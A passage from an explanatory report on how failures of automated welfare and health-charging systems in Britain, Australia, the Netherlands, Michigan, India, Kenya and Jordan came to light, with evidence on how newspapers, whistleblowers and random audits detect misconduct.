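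The families and reporters could show that many suspensions were wrong, but they did not know how many, or what HMRC had known beforehand. Reporters obtained part of the answer through freedom of information requests. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* describes an internal assessment in which officials judged the risk of wrongful flags "remote" and the severity of any harm "minimal". They expected to catch problems at weekly meetings quickly enough to halt the scheme.

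According to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, HMRC's pilot had flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left the country. The borders inspectorate had also reported in September 2025 that Home Office data was "often incomplete, inconsistent, or simply wrong". Both official sources had evidence of the flaw before the first newspaper story, but only the pilot concerned benefits, and HMRC had not published its results.

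Organisations that advise claimants could also have given a warning. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds, told reporters that it would have pointed out the risk to people in Northern Ireland if asked. It learned of the checks only when The Detail rang for comment.

The Treasury Committee, which oversees HMRC, took up the case after the press reports and received a first national count in November. A written question from the opposition MP Andrew Snowden then produced a much higher one. The National Audit Office began its fieldwork in February 2026 and published in June. Its staff could read unpublished files and analyse HMRC's case data, which let them correct the explanation in the documents that The Detail had obtained. Those documents stated that HMRC removed the PAYE check to "streamline" the process, but the auditors established that the main reason was a lack of experienced staff.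 They also established that no single senior official had been responsible for the scheme.

The courts played little part in exposing the failure. Law Centre NI, a legal charity, called the suspensions arguably unlawful and credited press reports and parliamentary questions with getting HMRC to lift them in Northern Ireland. Families who got their money back within weeks probably saw little reason to sue. As of April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63 each.

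### Why the count of wrongly suspended families changed

Newspapers reported a different number of legitimate claimants almost every month. HMRC later revised the figures, and the final ones for 2025 are well below those the press had reported in good faith.

| End of month | Eligible families, as first reported | As restated by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
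| December 2025 | about 17,000 | 12,800 |

The October and November counts in the middle column are from The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, and the December count is from Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The restated figures are from Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, to the Treasury Committee.

HMRC explained the difference in a letter in March 2026. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), the early counts had wrongly included cases that staff had screened but never opened. Those families were legitimate claimants, but they had never lost a payment. The gap is about 4,200 families in both November and December, which fits a single batch of misrecorded cases. HMRC had also undercounted affected families in Northern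 Ireland, where the same review raised the number from 346 to about 800.

The percentages also moved because HMRC closed the easy cases first. In November it cleared thousands of families from PAYE records or by telephone, while the cases it would find ineligible mostly stayed open until January and February. In the restated figures, 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, compared with 41% of those closed by the end of February. In December the press reported that only 4.3% of the families had claimed incorrectly. That figure was 1,019 confirmed cases as a share of all 23,794, although about a third were still undecided. HMRC's own forecast was no better, with an internal document still putting the expected share of ineligible claimants at 64%, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

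The National Audit Office's press release gives a lower figure, stating that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. That figure covers the 8,829 people HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry but leaves out the 5,327 it later cleared through PAYE, who also lost their payments without warning. The total was therefore 14,156, or 59% of all those suspended. By late July 2026, HMRC had counted about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible claimants.

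Even these numbers are uncertain, because HMRC did not always know whether a family had left the country. It ended payments to families who never replied. In January 2026 some 5,600 cases were still open, and Marks told the committee that these claimants had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Tina Pearson at first ignored her letter because she thought it was a scam. A family that did the same and never followed it up would now be counted as having emigrated. In the pilot, about 14% of the decisions against claimants were overturned on appeal. Errors also went in claimants' favour, since some people who had moved abroad could have confirmed their residence by telephone without proof.

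The figures for Northern Ireland leave less room for doubt. Of 826 families there, HMRC found 744 eligible, or 90%.

### Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and MiDAS

The British families got an explanation in the first letter and a national audit within a year. People in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan knew just as quickly that something was wrong, but took much longer to prove it.

Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from 2015, compared the earnings that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not agree, the scheme could spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treat any excess over the reported earnings as undeclared income. Both this calculation and its legal basis were flawed. A hypothetical student who earned A$13,000 in six months of full-time work, and then claimed benefits while earning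 nothing, would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year. The government would then demand some of the benefit back, and the student would have to disprove the debt with payslips that might be years old.

Recipients complained in large numbers from late 2016. Campaigners collected their stories online under the name #NotMyDebt, which showed that strangers in different states had received the same kind of bill. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and criticised how the government had carried out the scheme, but the scheme continued. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped almost nobody except the person whose case he had heard. The government conceded that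 such a debt was unlawful only in 2019, when legal aid lawyers brought a case to the Federal Court. In 2023 a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, established that government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality before it began.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority stopped the childcare benefits of a large group of parents in 2014 because they used the same childcare agency, which it suspected of fraud. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of them, could see the pattern because they shared an agency. The national ombudsman found in 2017 that the authority had treated these families unfairly. But the authority withheld much of the evidence, and some parents who asked for their own files received pages of blacked-out text. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw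 and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published what they could obtain. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

The Dutch tax authority also used a self-learning model to select applications for closer checks, and a nationality other than Dutch could raise an applicant's score. The victims could hardly have discovered this themselves. Parents fought over stopped payments and enormous repayment demands for years before the public learned much about the model. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

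Michigan began using MiDAS in 2013. The system compared what unemployed people had told the state with what their employers had reported, and it could turn a discrepancy into a finding of fraud without staff review. The state's unemployment agency sent many of its questions to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. Lawyers and legal clinics saw many clients with nearly the same story and recognised that the findings had a common source. They sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. The state then re-examined automated findings and concluded that the great majority of those it reviewed were wrong.

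### What outside auditors need: Rotterdam and an American health algorithm

Rotterdam's model scored each welfare recipient, and the city called in people with high scores for an investigation. A recipient who had to bring bank statements to an interview would have had no reason to suspect a model, because welfare offices have always checked some of their clients. The investigation did not necessarily stop anyone's payments, but it was intrusive even for those who passed.

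In 2021 Rotterdam's audit office warned that the model might produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, together with the magazine Wired, later obtained the model and its data through freedom of information requests and published its tests in 2023. The reporters could change one characteristic of a fictional recipient and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise it. A list of the model's inputs would have revealed that the city considered language, but not how much language affected the score or how it combined with the other inputs.

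Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) needed a different kind of access for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white ones. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Patients who weren't offered extra care received no letter that they could complain about.

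The researchers could find this without running the algorithm on invented patients, because they had a hospital's records of each patient's score, race and actual state of health. The health data mattered most. Running a model, as the reporters did in Rotterdam, shows who gets a higher score but not whether those people commit more fraud. To find that out, an auditor also needs reliable outcomes, preferably including those of people the model did not select. Both studies depended on an institution handing over the model or the records, either by choice or because the law required it.

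### How the channels depended on one another

Victims noticed first in four of the five public-sector cases, but each had only one letter and could prove at most one error. The people who recognised the pattern were all in a position to see many cases: an MP with a constituency office, a lawyer with several similar clients, a campaigner with a website, or a reporter whose first story brought in more calls. None of them could order an agency to open its files. Committees, courts and auditors could, but they mostly got involved after others had shown there was a problem.

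The dependence is clearest in Britain, where the Treasury Committee drew on newspaper reports and the newspapers reported the figures that MPs obtained. In Australia, Carney identified the scheme's central flaw in a 2017 ruling, but with no published decision for lawyers and reporters to use, the scheme ran for two more years.

Rotterdam fits this account least. No victim raised the alarm, but the audit office could examine the model without a complaint, much like the "police patrols" described in oversight theory. The city stopped using the model before any reporter had tested it. An auditor with the right access and skills can therefore work without the other channels, at least for a time. But by then the model had been in use for about four years, and residents learned how it treated particular groups only after reporters had used a freedom of information law to test it.

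Failures can take years to prove even where institutions are strong. Four of the five took three years or more, and these are only the cases that came out. The delay in the British case is short partly because it is counted without the pilot. The 1,411 eligible families in the pilot lost their payments in the same way as those in the rollout, the earliest of them in spring 2024, about a year and a half before the first headlines. They came from a random nationwide sample, so an affected parent was unlikely to know another.

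## What newspapers, insiders and auditors each add to detection

Incident records can show who revealed a failure, but not whether somebody else would have revealed it if that person had stayed silent. To learn what a detection channel adds, researchers must compare similar places or organisations with and without it. Nobody has done this for AI incidents. Economists have done it for company misconduct, disaster relief and corruption, using newspaper closures, audit lotteries and the sudden collapse of an accounting firm.

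### When a newspaper closes

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied 33 American daily newspapers that closed between 2003 and 2015. They followed 1,357 nearby facilities of listed companies, such as factories, shops and warehouses, from three years before each closure to three years after it, and compared the changes there with changes elsewhere in the same state. After a closure, violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and the resulting penalties by 15.2%.

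The pattern of the results makes it unlikely that a declining local economy both ruined the newspaper and led companies to cut corners. The increase was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and at facilities of large companies and those that local papers often wrote about. Less prominent companies in the same county faced the same economy. Heese and colleagues also found an increase when they looked only at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers.

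The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Most facilities pay no penalty in a given year, so the researchers added one dollar to every total before taking logarithms. The 15.2% figure would have been different if they had measured penalties in thousands of dollars. A method that handles zeros directly also showed an increase.

The study counts only violations that federal agencies detected and punished, so it does not measure how many violations newspapers uncover. If reporters had been prompting many inspections, newspaper closures should have lowered that count. It rose instead, which suggests that companies broke more rules once nobody local was likely to write about them. Agencies may also have caught a smaller share of violations after the closures. If actual violations rose by 10% and the share caught fell by 8%, the recorded count would rise by only about 1%.

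For AI, this is evidence that the prospect of press coverage changes what organisations do before anyone exposes them. That effect would matter for choices like HMRC's decision to move a safeguard to the end of the process, but less for faults that nobody in the organisation knows about. The American counties also kept their federal inspectors after the newspaper closed. Few countries send inspectors to benefits offices to test the software, so losing a newspaper could do more damage there.

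A surviving newspaper may not expose much wrongdoing either. Heese and colleagues cite earlier research in which local papers slanted their coverage in favour of companies that advertised with them. A paper that depends on government advertising has the same reason to cover a ministry favourably.

Newspapers can also affect how governments respond to problems that are already visible. When food production fell or floods damaged crops, Indian state governments increased food distribution and relief spending more where newspaper circulation was higher and where elections put more pressure on politicians (Besley and Burgess 2002). A government can hardly overlook a flood, so newspapers probably added more pressure to act than information. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on closures, because states with many newspaper readers also differ from others in ways that are hard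 to separate from circulation.

The Indian result applies best to AI failures that are already public, such as when a ministry has admitted an error and must decide how quickly to restore payments. It gives little reason to expect widely read newspapers to find a faulty risk score, which, unlike a crop failure, does not appear in harvest statistics.

### How often insiders expose fraud

The best evidence on insiders concerns fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items on each case to identify who started the events that exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the SEC, whose job includes policing such fraud, only 7%.

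The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members every two years about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and 55% of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly 24% of all the cases.

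The table compares these figures with the 202 AI incidents that Hadan and colleagues studied.

| Who or what exposed it | Corporate fraud (Dyck and colleagues) | Fraud against employers (ACFE) | AI incidents (Hadan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees or whistleblowers | 17% | about 24% | 1% |
| News media | 13% | not listed | 24% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 15% internal, 2% external | not counted separately |
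| Regulators, police and other authorities | 20% | 2% | 23% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | not listed | 3% | not listed |

The ACFE cases are a less useful comparison for AI than the corporate frauds, in which employees exposed their own company. An employer who is being robbed will usually welcome a tip. A benefits office whose software wrongly stops payments is not the victim, and a clerk who reports the fault may embarrass the people who bought the program. The ACFE cases also show how little of what insiders report reaches the public, since somebody alerted the media after the fraud was discovered in only 1% of cases.

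Technical monitoring uncovered few of the frauds, but those had typically lasted 7 months, compared with 12 months for frauds uncovered by tips and 18 for those found by external auditors. The shorter duration is encouraging, though software may catch the kinds of fraud that are easiest to spot early.

Corporate whistleblowers often suffered serious harm to their careers. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. In 45% of all employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Financial rewards made a clear difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most often available in health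 care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in all other industries.

By contrast, the researchers found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. Their data end in 2004, so they could only test the law over a short period.

### Why AI records name so few whistleblowers

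Hadan and colleagues credited whistleblowers with exposing only 3 of their 202 incidents. One possible reason is that many AI incidents have no insiders. The clearest examples are the 78 cases of fakes and impersonation, since someone who makes fake nude pictures at home has no colleagues to report him. But even if all three whistleblower cases were among the other 124 incidents, they would make up only 2.4% of them.

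Even where there are insiders, each may know too little to recognize a failure. The provider's engineers understand how a score works but rarely learn what happened to a particular family, while the clerk who meets the family sees only a status code. In an accounting fraud, by contrast, one bookkeeper may see both the real invoice and the false entry. Dyck and colleagues estimated that people without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud.

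The lack of rewards is a more promising explanation for the gap between the two fields than weak legal protection. A whistleblower who reports false hospital bills can claim a share of the money the government recovers. When a program wrongly stops benefits, the government has saved money, so there is no recovery to share. Weak protection surely keeps some people silent, but it does not explain the gap. American employees had little protection for most of the years the fraud study covers and suffered badly for speaking up, yet they still exposed 17% of the cases.

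Third, insiders may have told reporters, who then received the credit. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only if the story cited no particular source, not even an anonymous one. They still could not rule out secret tips, so even their 17% figure for insiders may be too low. Hadan and colleagues worked from much shorter incident reports, in which an unnamed source is easier to miss.

Whistleblowers are credited with 3 of the 124 incidents that don't involve fakes or impersonation. To reach 17%, they would need about 21, so insiders would have to be behind 18 of the 49 incidents credited to news media, or 37%. That share is high but not implausible for stories about what happens inside companies and ministries. Most of the gap could exist because many incidents have no insiders and because insiders go uncredited in others. Applying the fraud study's stricter rule to the 49 media cases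 would test this.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

The European Union has the broadest of the recent rules. Since August 2026, its AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers private and public employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. They can report inside their organisation or directly to an authority. The directive protects those who go to the press only under certain conditions, for example if an authority has failed to act on their report or if they have good reason to fear retaliation. Protection also requires a suspected breach of the law, so a clerk who reports that a lawful system makes too many mistakes may not be covered.

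California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to companies that train the AI models requiring the most computing power, and its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report violations of the law, or dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The law does not mention reporters. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so a program that wrongly stopped 10,000 benefit payments would not count. A clerk in a Californian benefits office would have to rely on the state's general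 protection for employees who report violations of the law.

US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about violations of federal law involving AI, or about substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

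None of this protects a clerk at a ministry outside the EU and the United States who uses an imported system and notices that it keeps flagging the wrong people. She may be the only person who sees both the system's output and the families it affects. The Californian law protects some of the provider's employees, but she works for the deployer. A European authority might read her report about a provider that sells in Europe, but it could not stop her own government from dismissing or prosecuting her. She has only the protection her own country offers, and if its courts are weak, they may be unable to enforce it against the ministry.

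### What random audits found in Brazil

An audit by outsiders does not depend on a clerk having the courage to report a problem. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each one, examining the accounts, inspecting building works and hearing complaints from residents. The government published a summary of each audit and sent it to the media.

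Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the lottery to measure how publishing audit results affected mayors. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004. Because some municipalities were randomly audited before the election and others after it, they could compare mayors with equally bad reports whose voters saw the results before the election with those whose voters did not.

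In the preferred estimate, publishing a report with no corruption violations raised a mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.8 percentage points, and each violation reduced that figure by about 7 points. Publication therefore lowered the chance by about 7 points for a mayor with two violations and about 14 for a mayor with three. In places with one local radio station, publication raised the chance by 17 points for a mayor with a clean report and lowered it by 11 for a mayor with two violations.

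The estimate behind these figures leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them roughly halves the effect, which could then be due to chance. Even in the preferred estimate, the 95% confidence interval for each additional violation runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of 1. The lottery also did not determine which towns had a radio station, though the result held up when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, population and political competition.

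Audits had effects beyond the vote. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, by Avis, Ferraz and Finan, found that previously audited municipalities had 8% less corruption and were 20% more likely to face subsequent legal action. In an experiment by Benjamin Olken in 608 Indonesian villages, which Ferraz and Finan cite, central audits reduced corruption in infrastructure projects more than monitoring by the villagers did.

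The Brazilian auditors found the violations without help from the press, and radio then increased the electoral consequences for mayors. A country with weak newspapers could still learn a good deal from audits of its AI systems if the auditors are independent of the deployer. In Brazil, federal officials audited local governments. They could audit a town's welfare software in the same way, but a national ministry would need an auditor it does not control. Audit findings can affect votes only where the government can lose an election.

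Auditors' work would be harder with AI. A fake receipt is evidence of fraud, and an auditor can visit a school to check that it exists. But an auditor can't tell from a high risk score alone whether it is correct, so an audit team would have to investigate a random sample of people, both flagged and unflagged.

Detection also depends on whether auditors regard such failures as their responsibility. The share of the corporate frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals of 2001 and 2002 and a new standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. They had a reason to hold back, since half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year.

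### How much goes undetected

All these shares cover only failures that somebody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of the energy company Enron, one of the scandals behind the increase in auditors' detections, to estimate how many frauds nobody finds. Enron collapsed in late 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after. Andersen had audited about a fifth of the large listed companies in the United States, and these clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors did not want to take on another Enron, and investors and reporters were also suspicious of Andersen's former clients.

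This was a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changed the circumstances of one group much more than those of another. Before the collapse, fraud seems to have been about equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. If the new scrutiny brought all the existing fraud at Andersen's former clients to light, their rate of exposed fraud shows how common fraud really was. At other companies, only the usual share came to light. Dividing one rate by the other gives that share:

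share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients

If 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, the usual channels would detect one fraud in three. The economists compared 353 former clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their best estimate was that 33% of fraud is normally detected, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light, so the true figure would be around 10%.

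The scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some frauds. If it found only 80% of them, the normal detection rate would be about 26% instead of 33%. The rate could also be higher than 33%, because nervous new auditors may have objected to accounts that were merely debatable. The difference between the two groups disappeared in the following years, as one would expect if the extra scrutiny had caused it.

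The method could apply to AI, but the 33% detection rate does not. Large American companies have investors who can profit from exposing fraud, and their accounts follow common rules. A benefits office has neither, so its detection rate could well be lower.

Suppose a company that supplies scoring software to 60 public agencies goes bankrupt because its owners stole from it. A new provider tests every old system before taking it over and finds serious failures at 12 of the agencies, or 20%. Over the same period, failures come to light at 16 of 240 similar agencies that use other providers, or 6.7%. The usual channels would then detect about a third of the failures, though with so few cases the 95% range would run from about 17% to 67%.

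If the company went bankrupt because its software was bad, its customers would already have had more failures than other agencies, and the calculation would wrongly count those extra failures as better detection. Whatever the reason for the bankruptcy, one provider's customers often share the same code, so 12 failures may be a single fault found 12 times. Researchers would also need a list of which agencies use which systems, and the new provider would need old records and reliable information about the people those systems had scored.

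A government could measure how many AI failures complaints, newspapers and courts reveal by choosing agencies by lottery, as Brazil did with municipalities, and having outside auditors examine their systems thoroughly. If the audits found serious failures at 20% of the chosen agencies, while the other channels revealed them at 5% of the remaining agencies over the same period, those channels would be catching at most about a quarter of such cases. Random selection would keep differences between providers from biasing the comparison.

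## How failures come to light where these institutions are weak

A country with a timid press and weak auditors may still have a supreme court that hears a poor family's case, or a foreign lender that publishes its loan documents. Reporters and campaigners have used courts and loan documents like these to expose failures, and a few other cases have come out through public anger or leaks. Because the cases below are only the ones that surfaced, they show how failures can be exposed in such places, but not how often this happens.

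Kenya's test for setting health contributions is a simple form of machine learning, and the Indian state of Telangana says its welfare system uses machine learning to match names. The other systems do not require machine learning. They rank families with a formula, compare official records or filter internet traffic by rules, and the one in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou displayed a colour that officials had chosen.

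### Telangana's cancelled food cards

Telangana provides heavily subsidised grain to families that hold a food security card. A family is ineligible if, for example, it earns too much or owns a car. In 2016 the state began checking eligibility with Samagra Vedika, a system developed by Posidex Technologies and first used by the Hyderabad police. It searches as many as 30 government databases for entries that seem to belong to the same person. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software treats entries as a match if they are similar enough. If it links a claimant to a car, it marks the family as ineligible. Officials can overrule it, but they must give reasons and evidence.

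Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016 and rejected her renewal in 2021 because the system had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A local charity, ASEEM, helped her trace the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials then admitted the mistake but still refused her the card, saying the family earned too much. The reporters found that this was untrue.

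The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, produced the story with support from the Pulitzer Center in Washington, and Al Jazeera published it. Foreign backing paid for about a year of reporting, but it did not give the reporters access to the government's files. In *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)*, Tapasya (2024), one of the reporters, describes requests under India's Right to Information Act to two central and six state departments and 32 local offices. Almost all the departments evaded the questions or sent fragments. Some officials demanded that she attend hearings thousands of kilometres away. Telangana refused to release the source code because Posidex had "rights over" it.

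Two other approaches worked better. Tapasya persuaded some excluded people to file requests about their own data, and they were told in reply that an algorithmic decision had excluded them. The total number of cancellations came from S.Q. Masood, an activist at ASEEM who had taken the state to court and shared the case papers. Telangana's High Court had refused to hear his petition, according to the Deccan Herald, but in 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards by visiting the families.

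The case papers show that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. By July 2022, 491,899 families had applied for the court-ordered check. The state had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The reporters treat this as the minimum share of cancellations that were wrongful, and contrast it with the government's statement that the system links a car or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases.

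The 7.5% figure is less certain. Only about a quarter of the affected families had applied, and those who knew they were entitled were probably more likely to apply, so the rate among all families would be lower. But the checkers worked for the government that had cancelled the cards, and Bee's case shows that they could find a new reason to refuse, so the figure may also be too low. Some cancellations also predated the system, so it could not have caused them. A random sample of the cancelled families would give a better estimate, and researchers have already surveyed people in Telangana by phone about another benefit. The firmest findings are that the state restored thousands of cards after rechecking, and that the system had made wrong matches in all three cases the reporters visited.

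Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, replied that the old in-person checks had been opaque and led to corruption. He said several departments had tested Samagra Vedika and found "very high levels of accuracy". Neither the state nor Posidex has published data that would let anyone check this.

Very little changed after the story. Within days, South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was using the same system on new applications. In July 2025 a new state government began handing out more than 560,000 new cards (South First, 2025). A year later the state had about 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). Some wrongly excluded families may have received new cards, but nothing links those cards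 to the investigation. In July 2026 ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, were still asking the state to carry out the Supreme Court's order and audit the system. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports that the state was instead planning a single card for all welfare schemes, with AI profiling that would remove the "human interface" from decisions.

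### How reporters rebuilt Kenya's health contribution test

Reporters in Kenya could test the whole formula that the government uses to predict people's incomes for health insurance, rather than a handful of cases, because they could obtain the survey it was trained on. Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the old public health insurer in October 2024. Salaried workers pay 2.75% of their wages. Most Kenyans work informally and have no payslips, so SHA asks them about things like their roof, toilet and radio, predicts their income from the answers, and charges 2.75% of the predicted income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month.

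Africa Uncensored in Nairobi, Lighthouse Reports in the Netherlands and the Guardian worked on the investigation. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked SHA for the formula under Kenya's Access to Information Act. SHA ignored the request until the Ombudsman ordered it to respond. In November SHA named the survey and the 43 variables but withheld the coefficients, the numbers that determine how much each answer raises or lowers the prediction.

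To fill this gap, according to Lighthouse Reports, the team obtained the 2021 survey of about 17,000 households from the national statistics bureau. They fitted the published type of model to 80% of the households, separately for towns and the countryside, then tested it on the other 20% by comparing its predictions with the bureau's own estimates of each household's consumption. The model overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was right for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the richest.

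This pattern follows from the mathematics of linear regression. R² is the share of the variation between households that a model explains, and in the rural model it was 0.46. If a household is some distance below the average, the model will typically place it only 0.46 times that distance below. The model works with logarithms, so distances become ratios. Suppose an average rural household consumes 6,000 shillings per person a month:

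- A household that consumes half as much, 3,000 shillings, gets a typical prediction of 6,000 × 0.5^0.46, or about 4,360 shillings, which is 45% too high.
- A household that consumes twice as much, 12,000 shillings, gets a typical prediction of 6,000 × 2^0.46, or about 8,250 shillings, which is 31% too low.

The first household lives below the rural poverty line of 3,947 shillings, but the model would put it above the line. Better variables would raise R² and shrink these errors without changing their direction.

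The designers knew about the problem. In Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on an early version, said the government chose to assess rich households correctly even if that meant overcharging poor ones. He reasoned that a rich person who is undercharged "will never own up", whereas a poor person can appeal. The government was therefore relying on overcharged households to find its errors. Households can notice a wrong income prediction because the 2.75% rate is public. A community health volunteer in Nairobi told the reporters that most of the people she registers must pay 650 shillings a month, which implies an income of about 23,600. A street hawker who earns less than that can tell that her bill is wrong, but an appeal would correct only her own bill.

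The reporters also obtained an unpublished assessment that SHA had commissioned from IDinsight, an international consultancy. Days before the launch, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and proposed changes. On IDinsight's own survey data, the changes improved predictions for such households by 7%. When the reporters tried them on the 2021 survey, the share of low-income households placed in the right payment band fell from 54% to 47%. The two tests used different data, so both results could be right, but together they give little reason to think the changes solved the problem.

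The main uncertainty is how closely the reporters' model matches the real one. SHA may have cleaned the data differently or adjusted the results afterwards, and it has not said whether it adopted IDinsight's changes. The tests also used survey households rather than SHA's members, so they cannot show how many Kenyans have paid too much. The direction of the error is much more certain, because almost any model of this kind would err in the same direction.

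SHA did not answer the reporters' questions. Two days after publication, it defended the test as equitable and protective of low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). It also said it welcomed public scrutiny (Bosire, *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*).

In July 2026 President William Ruto announced that Kenya would abandon means-tested university funding, and a senator urged him to scrap the health scheme, SHA, for the same reasons, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). But SHA was still using its test in late November, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). By the end of March it had 16.8 million principal members, not counting dependants, and 4.8 million active contributors.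 Possible reasons for the difference include high premiums, distrust and unpaid hospitals.

### What a lender's documents revealed in Jordan and Serbia

Jordan's Takaful programme, which the National Aid Fund runs and the World Bank helps to finance, pays poor families between about $56 and $192 a month. It first excludes families that fail basic conditions, then ranks the rest from poorest to richest. The Fund says the ranking relies on 57 social and economic indicators, according to Digital Watch's *Poverty targeting algorithms expose flawed World Bank cash transfer program in Jordan*.

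The World Bank's involvement gave outsiders a second source of documents. Before the Bank approves a loan, its staff write an appraisal that explains what the money is for, whom the programme should reach and how the government will choose them. Progress reports follow while the project runs. The Bank publishes most of these papers, so a researcher can learn how a ministry selects families without asking it. In June 2023 Human Rights Watch published *Automated Neglect*, which combined the Bank's documents with interviews with applicants, recipients, officials and activists. The documents helped the researchers understand the programme's design, and the interviews showed how it affected particular families. AP (2023) reported, for example, that the programme left out some struggling owners of modest businesses.

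Loan documents and interviews cannot show how many families the formula ranks wrongly. It is also hard to tell from them whether families were turned away because of a faulty ranking or a shortage of money. If 100,000 poor families apply and the budget covers 60,000, a perfect ranking would still turn away 40,000. Human Rights Watch objected both to how the formula measures poverty and to ranking people for aid at all, and only the first objection concerns an error in the system. To measure that error, researchers would need the weight of each indicator and an independent record of what families live on, such as the Kenyan reporters had from the survey. According to Human Rights Watch, the Bank acknowledges that poverty-targeted programmes often miss people they should reach, but claims that the technologies it finances will make the targeting more accurate.

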